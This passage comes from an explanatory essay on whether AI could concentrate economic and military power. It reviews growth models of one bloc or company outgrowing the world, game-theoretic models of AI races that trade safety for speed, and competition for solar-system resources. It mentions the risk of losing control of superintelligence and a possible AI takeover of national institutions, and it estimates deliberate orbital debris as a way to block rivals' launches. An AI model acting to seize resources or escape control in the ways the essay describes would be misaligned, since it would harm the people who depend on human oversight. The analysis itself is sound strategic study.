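Suppose the leader gains 5 points a month, the follower gains 1 through its own research, and copying closes 10 percent of the gap each month. The gap settles at 40 points, where copying gives the follower the other 4 points a month it needs to keep pace. If the leader speeds up to 10 points a month, the gap settles at 90. Copying can therefore limit a lead when the leader's pace is steady, but the limit keeps rising as long as the leader keeps accelerating.

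In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by copying, which at first provides 81 percent of its progress. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they do not measure how fast technology spreads between real competitors.

### What happens after the first exclusion

Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of the world economy. By Davidson's argument, 51 of them could form a trading bloc that excludes the other 49 and outgrows them. Once those 49 no longer mattered, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to take part in the first exclusion.

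Davidson gives four reasons why the threat might not deter a bloc. Its members might accept the risk, as people do when they stage a coup. They might share an ideology that gives them a reason to exclude outsiders but not one another. AI might let them make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country whose government can stop any part of it from breaking away. Davidson finds the reasons about ideology and government most persuasive.

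The problem looks more serious with a few separate powers. If B and C outgrew A, B would have 64 percent of the remaining economy and could then outgrow C. A would have 69 percent if it and C excluded B, and 56 percent if it and B excluded C. In each case, the smaller partner helps destroy the only power that could have joined it against the larger one. Because of the commitment problem, C would have good reason to refuse to join either A or B unless its partner could bind itself.

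Outgrowing the rest of the world would not by itself lock in the outcome, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others could then catch up by copying. Davidson suggests that the leader might make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space before that happened. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, but he is unsure whether any country would make that effort. The most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

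### Whether one company could do it

A company might coordinate better than a country, since it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals catch up. Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need physical capital, and might have only months before a rival matched its AI.

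Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months left. If these can copy themselves fast enough to double every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion of capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, assuming no growth elsewhere. Davidson originally expected that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because its AI might have improved far beyond AGI by the time the race began.

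Economic power could also become concentrated without explosive growth. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme scenario in which governments, fearing foreign competition, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb much of the world's energy and logistics industries, then become part of the national security state. Output could even shrink. The concentration depends on how expensive it is for newcomers to catch up with the leading AI. Carvalho expects these companies to be mainly in the United States and China, so the world could remain bipolar while very few people held power inside each country.

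### RAND's model of two competing blocs

Davidson leaves copying out of the formula and then treats it as an objection. A model from RAND, an American research organisation, includes copying from the start. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines its title term as a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening the leader's economic lead until the follower cannot recover. A small lead can qualify if it feeds its own growth, but a large lead that is shrinking does not.

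The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. It follows the gaps between them in technology, deployment (how widely each economy uses AI) and hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality and 4.6 means that the leader has 100 times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

Change in technology gap = *φ* + *λ*<sub>x</sub>Δ*x* + *β* min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

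Change in deployment gap = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λ*<sub>z</sub>Δ*z* − *τ* max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

Change in hardware gap = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λ*<sub>h</sub>Δ*h*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ*x*, Δ*z*, Δ*h* | the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware |
| Δ*y* | the income gap, which depends on the other gaps and on ordinary capital |
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware |
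| *λ*<sub>x</sub>, *λ*<sub>z</sub>, *λ*<sub>h</sub> | the effect of each gap on its own growth: the gap erodes if this is negative and feeds itself if positive |
| *β* | how much deployment improves technology, by providing data and experience |
| *ρ* | how much better technology increases deployment |
| *μ* | how much higher income increases investment in hardware |
| *τ* | how strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back |

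Diffusion enters the model mainly through *λ*<sub>x</sub>. A value of −0.14 means that half of a technology gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive value represents an intelligence explosion that helps the leader more than the follower.

When hardware is plentiful and AI progress does not feed itself, the important feedback runs between technology and deployment. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces data that improves the AI. Suppose the technology gap is 1. Deployment then grows until erosion balances the push from technology, which happens at a deployment gap of *ρ* divided by the size of *λ*<sub>z</sub>. That deployment gap pushes the technology gap up by *β* times as much. The lead grows if this push exceeds the erosion of the technology gap, or in other words if

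*βρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI without building more chips and data centres. The feedback now runs through money: higher income buys hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves technology and raises income again. The lead grows if

*βμ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>(*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*).

The sum *λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ* appears because extra hardware raises income, which pays for some of that hardware's replacement. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader if the leader can afford to relieve it faster than the follower can.

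In one of Sytsma's examples, the "stable gap", all three leads erode at a moderate rate (each *λ* is −0.15), *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, *βρ* is 0.08, which exceeds the *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub> value of 0.0225, so the lead grows. With scarce hardware, *βμ* is 0.01, which is less than −0.15 × −0.10, or 0.015, so the lead shrinks. The same two economies can therefore move towards dominance or equality depending on whether hardware is scarce.

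With these values and quick adjustment of ordinary capital, the lead shrinks very slowly when hardware is scarce, and its most persistent part takes about 32 years to halve. In Sytsma's 20-year simulation, the lead therefore looks lasting but limited, although the equations imply that the blocs would eventually become equal. Once the head starts have ended, the model's leads generally shrink towards equality or grow without limit, and nothing in the model locks three powers into shares of 45–35–20.

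In a more realistic model of copying, catch-up would become stronger as the gap widened. Sytsma notes that the gap could then settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit. The follower would survive, though perhaps with too little power to resist the leader.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and ordinary capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Depending on the combination, 20 to 24 percent of the runs converged towards equality, and 39 to 62 percent reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

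A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on the share of runs that converged. When capital adjusted quickly, for example, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent after a 3-month head start to 62 percent after 24 months. The tests for divergence do not include the head start, so in this model its length affects how far apart the blocs get but not whether they diverge.

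In the remaining runs, the gap widened but did not reach 100-fold. Sytsma reports that the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years. Such a world would still be multipolar in the ordinary sense, even if the model implied that the leader would become dominant much later.

Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs (96 percent) that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the deployment loop drove only 2. Deployment often starts the divergence but soon runs short of hardware, and investment in hardware has to take over. Runs with self-reinforcing AI reached the 100-fold gap after about 10 years on average, while the others usually took longer.

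These shares mostly reflect the range Sytsma chose for *λ*<sub>x</sub>, and they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *λ*<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is positive. The other ranges make *λ*<sub>z</sub> negative and keep *λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ* at or below zero, so a positive *λ*<sub>x</sub> guarantees divergence whether or not hardware is scarce.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing progress (a positive *λ*<sub>x</sub>), and 1,942 of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, about 5 percent, and more than half converged. The model therefore gives little reason to expect extreme dominance within 20 years unless a lead in AI feeds its own growth.

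Whether it would do so is very uncertain. Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, and then assumed that half of software progress affects overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. No historical evidence supports the positive part of the range or the ranges for *β* and *ρ*. The erosion estimates have somewhat better support, from how quickly research becomes obsolete and how quickly people adopted smartphones.

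AI that does research may not be enough to make progress self-sustaining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that sustained acceleration requires good returns to research on both the capability of AI researchers and the efficiency with which they run. Each time total research effort doubles, the results must at least double too, or each round of progress yields less than the next one requires. Better efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Even if both conditions hold, *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive only if the leader benefits more than a follower with similar AI.

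### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also tested two policies against the leader, starting when it was five times as rich as the follower. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" limits its foreign markets through technical standards, government purchasing rules and control over access to platforms. The table gives the percentage of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within 20 years.

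| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works much better against reinvestment because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. The medium version reduces *β* and *μ* by a fifth, tightens the hardware limit by 40 percent, and makes leads in technology and hardware erode faster. When strong denial fails to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delays it by an average of 6.9 years without self-reinforcing AI but only 1.3 years with it.

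Policy's weak results against self-reinforcing AI depend on how much effect Sytsma assumes it can have. Strong denial lowers *λ*<sub>x</sub> by 0.06, while the average positive value in the range is 0.25. In most runs that start with a positive value, *λ*<sub>x</sub> therefore stays positive after the policy begins, and the lead keeps growing. A policy that could shut down the leader's research would do better, but it might require force.

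Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting strongly. This fits the results for self-reinforcing AI, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it starts early, and that share falls quickly with delay. It fits less well without self-reinforcing AI, where strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points, though timing matters more for weaker versions. Strong denial still succeeds in 93 percent of cases when it starts after a fivefold gap has opened, compared with 30 percent for weak denial.

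The follower would also need a way to carry out these policies. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would have to cut the leader off from chips or supplies without hurting itself more. That might be possible if it controlled an essential component, as C does in one version of the three-power example. It would be easier still if several followers acted together, but Sytsma's model has only one follower and leaves out alliances, war and the loss of control over AI. Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, since a large shock or a change in policy could end it.

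### Why many economists doubt that growth will explode

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its coauthors asked 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median person in every group predicted substantial progress in AI but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Even if AI progress is extremely rapid by 2030, annual growth is forecast to reach 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

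If the leader grew by 3.5 percent a year and the follower by 2.4, the leader would gain only about 24 percent on the follower in 20 years. The 100-fold gap in RAND's simulations requires a difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year.

Much of the disagreement concerns bottlenecks. Coey (2026) says in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists expect slower growth largely because they think bottlenecks in production will seriously limit what AI can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call them "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, every task is essential, and an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

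A simple case with two tasks shows how much this matters. Suppose total output is

*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub>),

where *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> are the amounts of each task that get done. If both are 10, output is 5. If AI raises the first to 100, output rises only to about 9. Even an infinite amount of the first task would bring output only to 10, because people still do the second task at the old speed.

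Jones and Tonetti fit a fuller model to American data. In the model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the fast-moving computer industry, output becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that the vast majority of weak links must disappear before growth can accelerate much.

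Other models allow explosive growth more readily. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines take over more tasks as the economy accumulates data and capital, and output becomes infinite in finite time even though data brings diminishing returns. A literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The models differ mainly on whether AI and robots will eventually do all the essential tasks, and how soon. Davidson and Sytsma assume they will. Data on past growth cannot settle this, because no economy has ever automated everything.

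A long delay would not rule out dominance, because an explosion in 2060 would still come very early in a future that might last millions of years. But the delay would give followers decades to copy the leader, build their own industries and negotiate. Bottlenecks could also protect a small power directly. If A automates almost everything but still depends on a component that only C can make, A's output is limited by what C will sell, and C can ask for a growing share of A's wealth until A learns to make the component itself.

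## Game theory: when rivals race and when they hold back

Growth models take each power's speed as given and calculate who ends up ahead, so they don't explain why a power would choose that speed if haste makes a disaster more likely. Game theory treats speed as a choice that depends on what each power expects its rivals to do. Most models of AI races solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

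### Safety as the price of speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the first formal model of a race between several teams to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

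Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

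*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

and teams take every precaution if this comes to 1 or more. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams are completely safe, three choose a safety level of 0.67, and five choose 0.4. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster in percent, along with the risk when teams know more.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
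| 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 3 | 33 | 50 | 53 |
| 5 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

Less hostility makes the race safer. If *e* falls to 0.5, the three risks for three teams drop to 0, 25 and 32 percent.

Knowledge is harmful here because it lets teams recognize a near tie and lower their safety in response. Suppose *e* is 1 and the best team knows that it leads by 0.3. It has to lower its safety to 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up could undercut it and still have some chance of a safe success.

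Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

The finding that knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk has not held up as a general rule. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) notes that a competitor who is uncertain about a rival may overestimate it and invest too much in capability.

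### Pausing or racing

Because governments rarely fine-tune a safety level, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states developing superintelligence a simpler choice. Each can race, with a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible, which removes that risk but slows it down. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. It is higher than the researchers' typical forecast of about 5 percent for human extinction because it also covers disasters such as a permanent loss of control.

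Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard, with 0 meaning that they are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states whoever causes it. It can be greater than 1, which would make the disaster worse than a safe win is good.
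- Uncertainty, *σ*, weakens the link between capability and victory.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/*σ*</sup>),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e<sup>0.15/*σ*</sup>.

Suppose two equal states have *σ* at 0.1 and *W* at 1. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if they both pause or both race, and a state that races alone has an 82 percent chance. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so racing is better only if *C* is below 1.59. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning and still faces the danger from the rival's AI. Racing is then better unless *C* is above 8.86. The table shows the expected value for one state at three levels of *C*.

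| *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Trust decides |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The second row is a trust game, in which each state wants to do what the other does. The states will pause if they trust each other and race if they don't, and in either case neither can gain by switching alone. With *C* at 10, a state pauses even if it is sure that its rival will race.

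The fourth outcome, in which only the laggard races, requires a gap between the rivals. If Δ is 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, so it gains little by taking risks. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone. For any *C* between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Below that range both race, and above it both pause without needing to trust each other. Human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) behaved similarly, with those who were behind more inclined to choose unsafe development.

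A clear lead therefore makes a joint pause easier to secure in this model, since equal states need a *C* of 8.86 before they will pause without trust. More uncertainty also makes a pause easier. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, a state that races alone against an equal has only a 68 percent chance of winning, and both pause once *C* passes 2.16. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins.

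This also means the model can't represent a lasting balance of power between the two states. A pause changes how safely the race ends, but one state still wins, and it takes everything if *W* is 1.

### How belief in lock-in can drive a race

Lock-in affects these choices mainly through *W*. Losing would do little long-term harm to a power that could copy the winner's technology and recover within a few years, but the loser would have no second chance if victory settled who ruled for millions of years.

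Suppose two equal states both put *C* at 1.5, with *σ* at 0.1. If they think a loser would soon recover and set *W* at 0.2, both pause. If they set *W* at 0.7, the outcome depends on trust, and if they set it at 1, both race. The technology and its dangers are the same in all three cases, and only the states' belief about what defeat would mean differs. States could therefore race because they wrongly believe that victory would be permanent.

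Losing control of a superintelligence could be permanent too, so a state that takes lock-in seriously has reason to raise *C* as well as *W*. Its choice then depends on which outcome it fears more. Roussel and colleagues don't let *W* exceed 1, so a rival's victory can never be worse than getting nothing, but some governments may disagree. Suppose one of the two equal states thinks permanent rule by its rival would be just as bad as losing control of AI. Its own safe victory is then the only good outcome. Racing raises the chance of that from 50 to 69 percent if the rival pauses, and from 18 to 43 percent if the rival races, so the state will race however bad it thinks losing control would be.

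*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example with the same logic. In the example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance and a loss of control equally bad. A government that cares above all about national survival would go ahead.

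### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing, starting from the racers' own belief that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Only a very sudden jump in AI ability could give such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump is also when AI is hardest to control. Whoever controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies could probably also overpower their own country's institutions, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one.

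Because of these dangers, *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust game. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

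The 11 percent depends entirely on how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone. For two equal states with *W* at 1, restraint is better only if *C* is above 1.59, and nobody has measured *C*. Even a state that accepts that all three dangers are real might think they are small, or think that its rival believes they are small.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts instead from the prisoner's dilemma and revises it in two steps. Only the order of the numbers matters.

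| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After reducing the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The winner's advantage, *W*, may be limited because dominance could require a very large lead. An AI several generations ahead of its rivals might defeat them, while one that is a single generation ahead might not. Military strength may also continue to depend on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, which take time to build. Rivals can steal or imitate the leading AI. The sudden acceleration most likely to produce a huge lead is also likely to leave no human government in control. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare add that the military AI race has no finish line, and that a leader whose knowledge leaks may speed up its competitors. These points weaken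 the case for a high *W* but don't settle it, because models of economic growth disagree about how far a lead would compound.

The last row of the table discourages racing less than it may seem to. A state no longer gains anything by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. A state with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint needs more support than this, and they offer two further reasons. The first is that cooperation would bring benefits of its own. If these raised the payoff from mutual restraint even slightly above 3, the last row would become a trust game. They also argue that a rival's choice isn't fixed, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. The expectation that rivals will race can therefore be self-fulfilling.

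Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to the United States and China. They say China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that haste could also lead to lock-in without a catastrophe, because a race might carelessly fix certain values and leave the world permanently worse than it could have been.

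### Restraint that rivals can watch

All these games are played once, but real competitors can see what their rivals do and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

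Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. If the risk of disaster above the safety line is below 0.5 per unit of time, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a slower pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they might race forever or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. If safety research speeds up to nine tenths of the top speed, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms then give up less growth by waiting for it.

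In the middle range, each firm can hold back because it knows the other will start racing if it doesn't. This threat is weaker when a firm can hide its progress. The longer new models stay secret, the bigger the lead a cheater can build before its rival reacts, and restraint may collapse if the delay is long enough. Knowing a rival's capabilities therefore makes restraint easier here, whereas it made the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues more dangerous.

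Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States may find such restraint harder than firms do. The threat to resume racing works only if the side making it can still catch up, and a state that expects a short lead to become permanent may not wait to see whether it does.

### Dividing compute between capability and safety

A competitor with a limited supply of chips can use them to make its AI more capable or to make it safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each player buys compute and divides it between the two, using *X*<sub>p</sub> for performance and *X*<sub>s</sub> for safety. Leaving out constants,

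performance = *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

safety = *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> / performance<sup>*θ*</sup>.

A player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety is its odds of not causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent *β* measures how much extra compute helps performance, and *α* measures how much it helps safety. A third exponent, *θ*, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

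One might expect cheaper compute to help, since players could afford more of both. When the players are identical, it reduces safety if

*θ* > *α* / *β*.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a player with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster buys four times as much compute but divides it in the same proportions. If *θ* is 0.5, that chance rises to about 93 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, it falls to about 86 percent, because the difficulty of making the system safe grows faster than the resources for it. Nobody knows *θ* for advanced AI, and it could be negative if customers bought only safe systems.

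Jensen and colleagues also let a government or chip supplier charge players different prices. A small discount for one player can make the race more dangerous, particularly if it brings that player level with its rivals. A large enough discount can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the favoured player gets so far ahead that it no longer has to hurry. The safest race is therefore one that only a single player can win, which conflicts with the goal of keeping the world multipolar.

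### Three or more powers

Roussel and colleagues model only two players because very few states have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. They expect extra players to make a joint pause harder to sustain. One reason is that every member has to be trustworthy. In the trust game with *C* at 3, a state should pause if it is at least 48 percent confident that its rival will. If a single defector is enough to spoil the pause and rivals decide independently, a state needs about 69 percent confidence in each rival when it has two, and about 86 percent when it has five.

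A two-player model also leaves out alliances and bystanders. In the three-power example, A and B might agree to pause, while C, the smallest power, sees its best chance to catch up. This is the outcome in which only the laggard races, except that two leaders must now decide whether to keep pausing, and each may suspect the other of using C as an excuse to resume racing. B and C could instead pool their research against A. That would reduce three players to two, but it could also narrow the gap between the sides, and the temptation to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

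Most models with many players are of companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts their effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects the arrival of AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, more compute for each firm can reduce the risk because firms spend some of it on safety, but above that number it makes the race more dangerous.

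Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives figures for labs that divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research, with safety fixed at 5 percent. Each lab decides how much the danger must fall for it to accept a month's delay. It counts only its own share of the danger, and delay lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize.

| Labs | Monthly fall in danger needed to accept delay (%) | Compute spent on capability research (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
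|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11 | 53 |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95 | 81 |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model to produce it with three labs. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single number, though the comparison also depends on how Gan fitted the model.

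The size of the prize has an effect similar to that of *W*. In the main version, the prize is half of the industry's final value. If it falls to a quarter, three labs cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 49 percent. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research lowers the probability only to 54 percent, because the labs put all the rest into capability and leave none for customers. If a common rule also limits their speed, the probability falls to 4 percent.

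Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead a firm to delay as well as hurry, because waiting lets it learn from its rivals' experiments. Delay is most plausible when a firm can arrive second without disaster, which someone who believes in a permanent victory would deny.

Restraint by one player reduces risk much less than restraint by all. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The labs would slow down without any rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. But foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, would also read those discoveries.

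## Physical and economic calculations: the race for unclaimed resources in space

Race models include a number for the winner's advantage but don't specify what the winner would own. The biggest prize may be resources in space. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of that. Nobody owns the rest. A power that captured one millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,000 times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight, without taking anything from anyone.

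That follows from physics, but it is less certain that a power could turn the energy into output, since materials might run short first. Tom Davidson accepts that caveat in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, and considers how a race for these resources would affect the balance of power. He again leaves out military responses.

### Keeping a lead or enlarging it

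In the weaker version of the argument, each power takes space resources in proportion to its economy. If A, B and C start with 45, 35 and 20 percent of output on Earth, they end up with the same shares of the solar system. The division then becomes much harder to undo, because followers can eventually copy a leader's technology but cannot collect sunlight that another power is already collecting. In Davidson's example, the United States reaches 90 percent of world output through faster technology. It would eventually lose that lead without space, but might keep it with 90 percent of the solar system.

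In the stronger version, the race widens the lead, so a country with 60 percent of output claims more than 90 percent of the solar system. Davidson thinks this is plausible but does not try to settle the question.

The advantage a power gains from a head start in space depends on how long the head start is compared with the time industry there takes to double. Suppose this industry builds copies of itself from free materials and doubles every month, and three powers, A, B and C, send up starting equipment in the ratio 45:35:20. If they all start together, they keep those shares. If A starts one month early, it has 62 percent when the materials run out, and if it starts six months early, it has 98 percent.

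*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how fast such growth could be if machines took Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use a tenth of their energy to lift material, and take five years to turn it into collectors in the right orbits. More collectors supply more energy for lifting, and the planet is gone in 31 years. Most of its mass leaves in the last four years, so a rival who started four years later and worked at the same pace would find most of Mercury already taken.

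If machines can do all the work without people, the feedback follows from arithmetic. Full automation is a conjecture, and so is the assumption that rivals would watch for three decades without interfering. Rivals would have good reason to interfere, since a power that owned nearly all the energy could later dominate them. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, but this would be an extreme case of the commitment problem.

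### Shutting rivals out

A leader with a short head start could try to lengthen it by stopping others from leaving Earth. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse examines one method, filling low orbits with debris. Accidental debris would not be enough to stop launches. A rocket crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes and currently has around a 1 in 2 million chance of a fatal collision there. Even on pessimistic assumptions about a runaway chain of satellite collisions, 78 percent of rockets would get through.

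Deliberate debris could do more. If a power released *M* kilograms of millimetre-sized pellets and every hit destroyed a rocket, each launch could expect about

1.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> × *M*

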